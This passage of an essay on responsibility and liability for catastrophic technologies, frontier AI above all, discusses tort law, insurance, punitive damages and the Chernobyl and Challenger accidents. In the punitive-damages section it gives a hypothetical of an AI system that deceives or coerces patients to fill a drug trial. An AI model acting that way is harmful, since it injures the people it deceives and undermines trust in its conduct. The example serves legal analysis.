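Official language can also hide the people involved. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares several definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defined AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and a United Nations panel's 2026 definition does not mention objectives.

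Hilbert observes that competition pushes developers to learn from failures in public use. He concludes that they should shift resources from prevention to correcting harm after release and compensating victims quickly. This may work for harms that people can repair, but it is a bad policy for a technology that might kill everyone.

### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Developers often appeal to competition as an excuse. The excuse can be set out as follows:

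1. If we do not build this technology, someone else will build it just as soon and just as dangerously.
2. Therefore, nobody would be better off if we refused.
3. An act is wrong only if somebody would have been better off without it.
4. Therefore, it is not wrong for us to build it.

The first premise may be true of a single engineer, whom a company can easily replace. It is much less likely to be true of one of the few companies that lead a field, because a rival might take longer or build something less dangerous. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and there is an 80% chance that a rival would build an equally dangerous version if the company refused. By refusing, the company would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, which means 160 million fewer expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

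The first premise can also be true only because developers believe it. If three companies each go ahead because they expect the other two to do so, their predictions will be correct, though all three might have preferred to stop. Researchers have sometimes held back together, as they apparently did during the recombinant DNA moratorium.

A person who does harm is a cause of it even if someone else would certainly have done it in their place, because causing something does not require making a difference to whether it happens. For example, a gunman who shoots a man dead has killed him, even if a second gunman would have done so a moment later.

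Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives a good reason to reject the third premise. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so the third premise implies that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. Someone who judges acts only by their results could still excuse a developer who would certainly be replaced by someone who would do exactly the same work, but developers are rarely in that position.

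Being replaceable does matter when people are deciding where they can do the most good. In another of Parfit's examples, four people are needed to raise a lift and save a hundred miners. If a fifth person is ready to take one rescuer's place, that rescuer should go and save ten people elsewhere. But a reason to leave good work to someone else doesn't make it permissible to do harmful work that someone else would otherwise do.

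Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs a job and is offered one in weapons research. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and work faster, so George could argue that taking the job would reduce the harm. Williams thought this calculation left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does. The argument also depends on George making a difference, so a company that uses it to claim that its participation makes a technology safer cannot also claim that its participation changes nothing.

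A company that would stop developing a technology if its rivals did has a duty to try to make a joint stop possible. It can say publicly what it would agree to, propose ways for outsiders to check that everyone is complying, and support laws that bind all of them. If it lobbies against such laws while saying that competition leaves it no choice, it is helping to maintain the competitive pressure it uses as an excuse.

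### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk and seven groups of people and organizations, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

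The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For nearly every risk, the median rating for these developers was 4 or 5 out of 5. The experts rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, also with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. But the affected public's median for responsibility was only 2 or 3 for most risks. So the harm would mostly fall on groups other than those best placed to prevent it. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

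They also warn of an "accountability sink", where so many contributors share responsibility that none of them bears it. They recommend leaving the main responsibility with developers and governments, and treating everyone else's efforts as an extra layer of protection.

The study is good evidence of what informed people expect, but agreement among experts does not settle a moral question. Its single rating combined what a group should do, what it can do and how much it contributes to the harm, so a high score could reflect any of these. The sample may overrepresent people who are especially worried about AI, and 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence data collection or analysis.

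### Assigning duties in advance

The simplest remedy at the solvent plant would have been to put one engineer in charge of the running total and give her the authority to refuse a change once the margin became too small. Without that authority, she would mainly have been someone convenient to blame.

Doorn studied how research teams could divide such duties fairly. Research networks often have no clear hierarchy, so each member may assume that somebody else is dealing with a danger. Members also disagree about what responsibility is. One may assign it to whoever deserves blame, and another to whoever can best prevent harm. Drawing on John Rawls, Doorn looked for a procedure that all members could accept as fair without first agreeing on a theory of responsibility.

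No list of duties will cover everything. The antenna manufacturer in Texas followed its contract and the law, yet it could probably have prevented five deaths by checking the riggers' plan. Teams therefore also need a general duty to speak up about dangers that nobody has been assigned to handle. The law could help by protecting firms that give safety advice in good faith, since fear of liability kept the manufacturer from helping.

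*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that hospitals should not be allowed to use an AI system until someone has documented who is responsible for each stage. The document would name those in charge of developing the system, testing it locally, monitoring it, training its users and reviewing incidents. It would also specify who can suspend the system and when responsibility passes from one party to another.

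A regulator that permits an experiment takes on duties of its own. It should decide beforehand what results would end the trial, make sure it will receive them in time, and have the power to act on them. The developer remains responsible even with the regulator's permission, because it may not have passed on everything it knows. If the developer misled the regulator, the regulator is less to blame for the approval. If several agencies each approve one aspect of a project, they can repeat the mistake at the solvent plant, so one of them needs the authority to judge the total risk and stop the trial.

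## Legal liability and harms too large to compensate

Tort law, the law of wrongful injuries, often lets people sue when someone neglects a duty and hurts them. It can compensate victims and give companies a reason to take care in advance. Both effects depend on the company having enough money to pay damages and on someone surviving to claim them.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

In January 1944 a row of barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge might have raised the alarm in time, but he had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He compared the burden of a precaution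 (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). On this formula, an owner is negligent to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours.

Suppose that the solvent company could fit a relief valve for $200,000, and that without it the plant has a 1% chance of an accident costing $50 million. If the valve would prevent every such accident, it would save $500,000 on average, so leaving it out is negligent. If it would prevent only a quarter of them, it would save $125,000, and the company may reasonably do without it.

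Hand admitted in a later case that these quantities are rarely measurable. If the possible loss is billions of lives, almost any precaution passes the test unless the probability is tiny, so the two sides would argue mostly about the probability, which nobody knows.

Victims must also identify a precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult when nobody understands why the technology failed. Courts seldom ask whether the company should have engaged in the activity at all, so a careful company may face no liability for harm from a process that is dangerous even when run carefully.

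### Strict liability for dangerous activities

In 1860, water from John Rylands's new mill reservoir in Lancashire burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's colliery. Rylands had hired competent people to build the reservoir and knew nothing about the shafts, but the English courts still held him liable. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords confirmed that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land must pay for the damage if it escapes, although it limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

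American courts developed a similar rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. If a court applied them to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, both sides could find support in them.

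| Factor | In favour of strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Developers themselves warn of serious harm | Most uses are harmless, and estimates of severe harm vary widely |
| Harm likely to be great | A failure could affect millions of people | No AI failure has yet killed people on that scale |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Developers cannot fully control what their systems do | Better testing and security would prevent many failures |
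| Not in common usage | Few companies build these systems | A large part of the public uses them |
| Unsuitable for its location | A system connected to the internet can do harm almost anywhere | No particular place is unsuitable, as a city is for blasting |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The public bears much of the danger without having agreed to it | The systems may bring large medical and scientific benefits |

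The later *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under this test, victims would no longer have to argue about how valuable AI is, but much would depend on what counts as common usage.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat frontier AI like dynamite or a pet tiger, whose owners must pay for the harm it causes even if they were careful. An obvious objection is that AI is far more common than pet tigers, and common usage counts against this kind of liability. The small number of companies developing AI does not settle the question. The *Restatement (Third)* suggests that supplying electricity can be in common usage even if a single company does it, because most buildings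 are connected to the supply. A defender of Weil's view could answer that training an unprecedentedly capable system is a different activity from providing a familiar chatbot. A court could accept this and still hold that ordinary chatbots are in common usage.

Another dispute is whether people who take ordinary care should still be liable for the harm they cause. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago. An appeals court refused in 1990 to hold the shipper strictly liable, reasoning that negligence law was adequate because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. This reasoning is much less persuasive when nobody knows how much care would be enough. But strict liability does not fit a danger that nobody could suspect, because such a danger is not foreseeable. It suits technologies that people know are dangerous but don't know how to make safe.

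*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that dynamite does harm within predictable limits, whereas a defect in an AI system's design may be impossible to identify. This is a serious problem under product liability, where a victim normally has to show that the product was defective. It matters less under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which requires the victim to prove that the activity caused the harm and that the harm was of the kind that made the activity dangerous.

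Another argument is based on fairness. Two drivers expose each other to similar risks, but the solvent plant endangers neighbours who don't impose a comparable risk on it. The legal scholar George Fletcher thought that people who impose such one-sided risks should pay for the resulting harm. Trout (2024) applies this idea to AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He adds that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the people who use their systems, especially as the systems become more autonomous.

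### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. However, since 1985 it has allowed a defence, often called the development risk defence, if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. Countries could choose not to allow it. After the thalidomide disaster, Germany had already made drug companies liable for undiscoverable side effects.

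Courts have interpreted the defence narrowly. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. In 2001 an English court rejected the defence in a case brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The court reasoned that doctors had known some blood carried the infection, even though for a time they had no way to tell which bags were infected.

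The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, including AI, and lets courts presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can still use the development risk defence, which protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect, but it covers what was discoverable while the product remained under their control as well as when it went on sale. A developer that keeps updating an AI system therefore can't rely only on what was known at launch. Member states may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

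The defence matters most for experimental technologies, because many of their defects are still unknown. Manufacturers argue that paying for undiscoverable defects would discourage useful inventions and that insurers could not price the risk. But the defence leaves victims to bear the loss. When a company releases a product partly to learn from its use, it seems unfair for the company to benefit from what it learns without compensating the first people the product injures.

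The defence may also weaken companies' incentive to do research. A company cannot escape liability by ignoring published science, but the test does not require it to produce new knowledge. If only a few companies have the equipment to investigate a danger, and none of them investigates it, the defect may remain undiscoverable and the defence available.

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, warned investors in 2026 that people may discover some of a model's capabilities only after its release, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). A developer's lawyer could use such a warning to argue that a particular defect was undiscoverable. A victim's lawyer could reply that the developer, like the doctors with the infected blood, already knew about the general danger. European courts will have to decide how specific that knowledge must be.

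### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Even a victim with an unanswerable case can collect only what the company has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $50 million would halve the risk. It would save society

0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

on average, which is ten times its cost. But the company cannot lose more than $1 billion, so under strict liability it saves only

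0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million.

A party is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. If such a party cares only about money, it will not take a precaution that costs more than it expects to save in liability. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

The legal rule makes some difference, because a company that takes due care is not liable for negligence and so saves the full 1% of its assets instead of half of that.

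| Company's assets | Average saving under strict liability | Average saving under negligence | Does it spend $50 million on the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $7 billion | $35 million | $70 million | Only under negligence |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Yes |

This advantage depends on the court knowing which precaution the company should have taken. Courts need less information to apply strict liability, but it works poorly against a company that can't pay.

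Liability also stops deterring additional harm once damages exceed what a developer can pay. Weil notes in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer, which would then have no financial reason to care whether more people died. If everyone died, nobody would sue, and the company would lose no more than in an ordinary bankruptcy.

### Can AI developers pay?

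In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt the leading AI developers. He chose that figure because no company seemed able to buy more cover, although American property and casualty insurers together held about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, but many start-ups could not, and he was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could raise the money.

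His figures date from mid-2025, and at least one of the companies has changed a lot since. Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts its cash at about $131 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of its price range. It could probably survive a $20 billion judgment, but damages for a million deaths would come to $10 trillion at $10 million each, close to the figures American agencies have used to value preventing a death.

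Victims also could not count on collecting anything close to Anthropic's market value, because its shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe. According to Observer, the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In a bankruptcy, its suppliers could compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also warns that it may be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

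These warnings do not show that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely, because companies that sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. But other evidence also suggests that insurance for AI harms is limited. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in filings for general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026. In 2025, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* relayed a disputed report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million, 1.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test.

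A company that has warned investors it may be unable to pay for a catastrophe can't later defend itself morally by telling the public that it expected compensation to make up for the harm. Investors who read the filing can decide not to buy the shares, but the public can't avoid the risk in the same way.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Requiring insurance could help with both compensation and prevention. Suppose the company worth $1 billion must buy $20 billion of cover. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $200 million at a 1% risk and $100 million at a 0.5% risk. If the insurer can tell that the company has taken the $50 million precaution, the company saves $100 million on its premium, which more than covers the precaution. If the insurer can't tell, the premium stays the same, and the company has less reason to take care because the insurer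 will pay most of the damages, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Insurers can respond by inspecting companies, setting safety conditions or making companies bear part of each loss. Trout's 2025 article gives examples of insurers that did this well, and of others that underpriced risks to win customers or made only superficial checks.

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear companies have to pay after an accident. By 2024 the operator of a large reactor site had to buy $500 million of insurance. If the damage exceeded that, every operator would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Victims of a sufficiently serious accident don't have to prove negligence. They also don't have to work out which supplier was at fault, because all claims go through the operator's cover. If the damage exceeded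 that total, Congress has promised only to consider what else is needed.

Trout's 2024 paper recommends a similar system for AI incidents that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit. He expects insurers to pool their funds and stop competing, which would let them pay for safety research and inspect developers without losing customers to laxer rivals. One nuclear precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that a mutual insurer requires its members to join. When a utility failed to heed its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives.

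*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, while acknowledging that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. The American nuclear liability system has never faced a very large claim. Insurers paid only about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident. The Japanese government estimates that compensation, clean-up and decommissioning after Fukushima will cost 23.4 trillion yen, or more than $150 billion, far above the American liability limit. Japanese law has no such limit, but it required TEPCO to carry only 120 billion yen of insurance, and the state has had to keep the company solvent.

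Trout defends a limit on liability by arguing that a company's assets already limit it. He proposes setting the limit well above what the company could pay and insuring the difference, and he doubts that a limit far beyond $200 billion would make developers more careful. His argument works only if the company is worth less than the limit. A limit of $200 billion could protect the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion at the victims' expense.

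Trout's 2025 article also revises his view of the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks competition, overconfidence and reluctance to pay for safety research that rivals can copy matter at least as much. He therefore favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, from a specialized insurer or one that the developers own jointly. He would not let each developer insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.

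### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

If a company couldn't pay for a catastrophe, courts could charge it for the risk when the same kind of fault does smaller damage. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill. Their injuries are limited, but the system might have pursued a more dangerous goal in the same way. Weil would make the developer pay punitive damages, a payment beyond the patients' own losses, for the catastrophe it risked.

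He would calculate the punitive share for each victim as

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm that nobody could practically compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is this victim's ordinary damages, and C<sub>T</sub> is the expected total of such damages from the system. E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure over all injuries. The measure is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only a tenth.

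Suppose releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and a court values each life at $10 million. Then

N = 0.000001 × 8 billion × $10 million = $80 billion.

If one patient's damages are $2 million out of an expected total of $400 million, and the injury has an average link to the catastrophic risk, the patient's share is 0.5% of N, which is $400 million when N is $80 billion. If the link is half as strong as average, the share is $200 million.

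This partly addresses the worry about gambles that turn out well, because the developer pays even if the catastrophe never happens. It would also give companies a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk itself. Weil would calculate N from what a reasonable person could have known when the company trained or released the system, so the court should not lower N just because everyone survived.

Punitive damages can be as impossible to collect as compensation for the catastrophe itself. The $131 billion that Mowshowitz attributes to Anthropic would cover the damages for a risk of about 1.6 in a million, and a company worth $1 billion could pay for a risk of only one in 80 million. At a 1% risk, N would be $800 trillion, roughly seven times what the whole world produces in a year. The proposal therefore works best for risks that are already very small, although damages too large to collect could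 still put a reckless developer out of business before it caused greater harm. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase, but the same insurers may be unwilling to cover punitive damages.

Nobody has good data for estimating N either. Weil suggests testing whether a system could carry out particular catastrophic plans and how likely it would be to do so. These tests would miss plans nobody had thought of, and the resulting estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

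A company might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says the formula must therefore give heavy weight to the link between preventing small accidents and reducing the larger danger. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also admits that liability deals poorly with catastrophes that come without smaller accidents first. Liability also would not make the first company in a race pay for pushing its rivals to hurry.

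American courts could not adopt the formula without a change in the law, as Weil accepts. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the patient's award would be 200 times those damages. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the case. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argued against three researchers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Liability makes a developer pay for harms that no regulator anticipated. But when the first accident could be too severe to recover from, it is a gamble to wait for a smaller one to reveal the danger, and a regulator can act before any accident happens.

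### Shared funds

Companies could instead pay into a common fund. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as possible models for AI. The American vaccine scheme uses a small tax on each dose to compensate injured people, who do not have to prove negligence. A fund can pay more quickly than a lawsuit, and it can pay even if the company responsible has gone bankrupt.

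But sharing losses equally weakens each company's reason to prevent them. If ten companies split the whole $100 billion loss in the earlier example, the precaution would still save $500 million in total, but the company that paid for it would keep only $50 million of that, exactly what the precaution cost. With eleven companies, it would lose money by taking the precaution. The fund could charge riskier companies more, but only if it could tell which they were.

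Tran also questions whether taxpayers should back such a fund. Vaccines protect people who never take them, which helps justify public support, while many AI products mainly benefit their makers and customers. Victims may also live in countries whose courts have no power over the developer. A fund works across borders only if governments agree to it and put in enough money, which did not happen for the Marshall Islands.

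### Stopping the activity in advance

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is the only one of these remedies that could directly prevent an extinction, but the person asking for it has to prove the danger before any harm is done. Since 2008 American courts have required anyone who wants a preliminary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 1% chance of killing everyone would apparently fail this test, although it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A more sensible test would require a lower probability for worse harms.

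In 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border of France and Switzerland, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case, and in 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal because the men had not shown a credible threat and the American government did not control the machine. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think the collider was safe, so the outcome was probably right. But the judges did not have to decide how large a risk would be acceptable, and it is hard to see how they could have weighed the physics themselves.

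Opponents have done better when they challenged whether an agency had followed the required procedure. In the early 1980s, researchers at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with genetically altered bacteria to protect them from frost, which would have been among the first deliberate releases of an altered organism. Campaigners sued the National Institutes of Health, which had approved the trial, and in 1984 a judge blocked it. An appeals court upheld the block on the trial because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The campaigners did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. The researchers went ahead in 1987, after further review.

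This kind of order suits dangerous experiments. The court can check whether someone competent has seriously investigated the risk without having to predict a catastrophe, and the delay ends when the investigation does. But such an order requires a law that obliges somebody to investigate, and private developers may not be subject to one. Outsiders also have to learn about the experiment before it begins.

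### Does paying make the risk permissible?

Some people may think that a developer who can pay for any harm is entitled to take the risk, and in some cases this seems right. In a storm in 1905, the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, and the waves repeatedly drove it against the dock. The crew did nothing wrong. The Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that staying was prudent, but made the ship's owner pay the dock's owner for the damage.

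The crew in that case were entitled to stay at the dock because leaving would have put the ship in great danger and a dock is easy to repair. The duty to pay concerned who should bear the cost of a decision that was already justified. If the waves had been crushing a man trapped against the dock, an offer to compensate his family would not have entitled the crew to stay tied up.

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why people should not be free to do anything to others as long as they compensate them. One of his answers was that people would live in fear of being harmed, and those who escaped harm would not be compensated for their fear. A company could meet this objection by paying everyone it endangers in advance. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death comes to $10 per person. Many people would accept that, as they accept slightly higher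 pay for slightly more dangerous work.

But workers can turn the job down. A company that puts $10 in everyone's bank account and then releases the technology has paid people for a risk they never agreed to take. The price also becomes absurd as the risk grows. At the same rate, a person would receive $1 million for a 10% chance of death and $10 million for certain death. Many people would refuse the first offer and almost everyone would refuse the second, especially if their children would die too, leaving nobody to inherit the money.

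Readiness to pay compensation still matters, because it is wrong for a developer to profit from a risky technology while leaving strangers to bear losses it could have covered. A developer that arranges insurance, contributes to a fund and accepts strict liability treats the people it endangers better than one that does none of these. But when the harm would kill the people entitled to compensation, the developer needs a justification that does not depend on paying them.

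## What industrial accidents show about accountability

After a disaster, investigators often depend on evidence held by the people they suspect. Courts may take decades to reach a verdict, and some of the people who made the important decisions may never appear in court. It helps to ask the same five questions about several accidents.

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | *Challenger*, 1986 | Bhopal, 1984 | *Titan*, 2023 |
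|---|---|---|---|---|
| What were people trying to do? | Power cooling pumps from a slowing turbine | Launch a space shuttle in unusually cold weather | Make pesticides cheaply | Take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre hull |
| What did someone already know? | The emergency rods could briefly speed up the reaction | Hot gas was burning the rocket seals | Earlier accidents had killed one worker and injured others | Sensors had recorded changes in the hull |
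| Who decided? | Plant managers, using a reactor designed and approved by others | Managers at NASA and its contractor | Managers in India and the United States, in disputed proportions | The chief executive |
| Who was exposed? | Workers, firefighters and people across much of Europe | Seven astronauts | Hundreds of thousands of residents | The chief executive and four others |
| Who was punished or paid? | A court convicted five plant officials and an inspector | Nobody stood trial, but the government and the contractor paid families | The American parent company paid $470 million, and a court convicted seven Indian managers | The chief executive died before anyone could charge him |

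### Chernobyl

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. If the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine lost outside power, its diesel generators would take most of a minute to replace it. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps until then as it slowed down. Earlier tests had not produced enough electricity, so in the early hours of 26 April 1986 the staff of the fourth reactor tried again.

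The operators at Chernobyl had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell to 30 megawatts and they could raise it only to about 200. They went ahead anyway. By then they had withdrawn nearly all the rods that absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. In this state, the reaction sped up whenever more of the cooling water turned to steam, which in turn produced more steam. As the turbine slowed, the pumps delivered less water and more of it boiled.

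The operators then started an emergency shutdown, which sent all the rods back into the reactor. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Water absorbs some neutrons too, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The reactor exploded within seconds. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power, but the rods probably made it much worse.

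Four months later, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), an account the experts then agreed with the agency's safety advisers, laid most of the blame on the operators. In July 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, to ten years each. Three others received shorter sentences. Several senior officials lost their posts, but nobody stood trial for the reactor's design.

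The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the safety advisers' earlier account and found that several of the supposed violations were not violations.

| Claim in 1986 | Conclusion in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, although there should have been one |
| The operators broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could approve this and had done so. It probably made no difference, but leaving the cooling off for about 11 hours was careless |
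| The operators disabled an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required them to disable it at low power, and a shutdown might have destroyed the reactor anyway |
| The operators kept too few rods in the reactor | They did, but they did not know how dangerous this was. The equipment that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from their controls and took 10 to 15 minutes |

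Soviet engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and said he would change the rods, but he did not, and nobody adopted the temporary restrictions he had recommended. Soviet experts left the problem out of their presentation in Vienna. They first acknowledged it at a conference in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it and the operators had been tried. The safety advisers admitted that they had found the original Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to work out another.

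INSAG-7, the 1992 report on the Chernobyl accident, did not clear the operators. It still called it reprehensible that staff had changed the test on the spot, when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, continued to dispute the details, and Nuclear Engineering International published his objections to both the 1992 account and the earlier one. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but Soviet officials had also had an interest in blaming him.

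The operators deserved some blame for continuing with an unstable reactor, since they knew the test was no longer going to plan. But they could reasonably have expected an emergency shutdown to slow the reaction. The people who knew about the danger had a much weaker excuse, because they'd had three years to change the rods or make sure that every operator understood it.

### *Challenger*

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections. A pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986 the rings in one joint failed, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

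The designers of the space shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to touch the rings that sealed the joints. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, engineers found a burned ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, kept flying the shuttle. Thiokol later calculated that gas could burn away at most 2.3 mm of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal after losing 2.4 mm. Managers treated the 0.1 mm difference as a safety margin. In April 1985, a ring in another type of joint lost 4.3 mm, although the latest model had predicted a loss of no more than 1.8 mm.

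After that flight, NASA formally barred further launches while the problem remained. Lawrence Mulloy, its manager for the boosters, then waived the restriction for six launches in a row. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the damaged rings, although nobody had fixed the problem. An engineer who requested this told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it". Staff marked the file closed five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy later said closing it was a mistake.

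The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette. After each safe return, managers concluded that they could relax their standards a little, although the rings were no stronger.

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about −3°C. They advised against launching below 12°C, the coldest any O-ring had been on a previous flight. That flight had also produced the worst leakage of soot past a ring, but the engineers had little other evidence. Managers compared only the flights on which gas had damaged a ring, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which had been in warm weather.

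With those flights included, the pattern is clear. Rings in the main joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

This calculation is a little unfair to the managers, because it uses a dividing line that somebody chose after seeing the results. The damage may also have had a cause other than cold. All four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the pressure in a leak test, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. But six of the 15 flights after that change had damage, and the chance that all four cold flights would be among those six by luck is still only about 1%. The managers had all these figures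 before the launch, and the calculation would have taken a few minutes.

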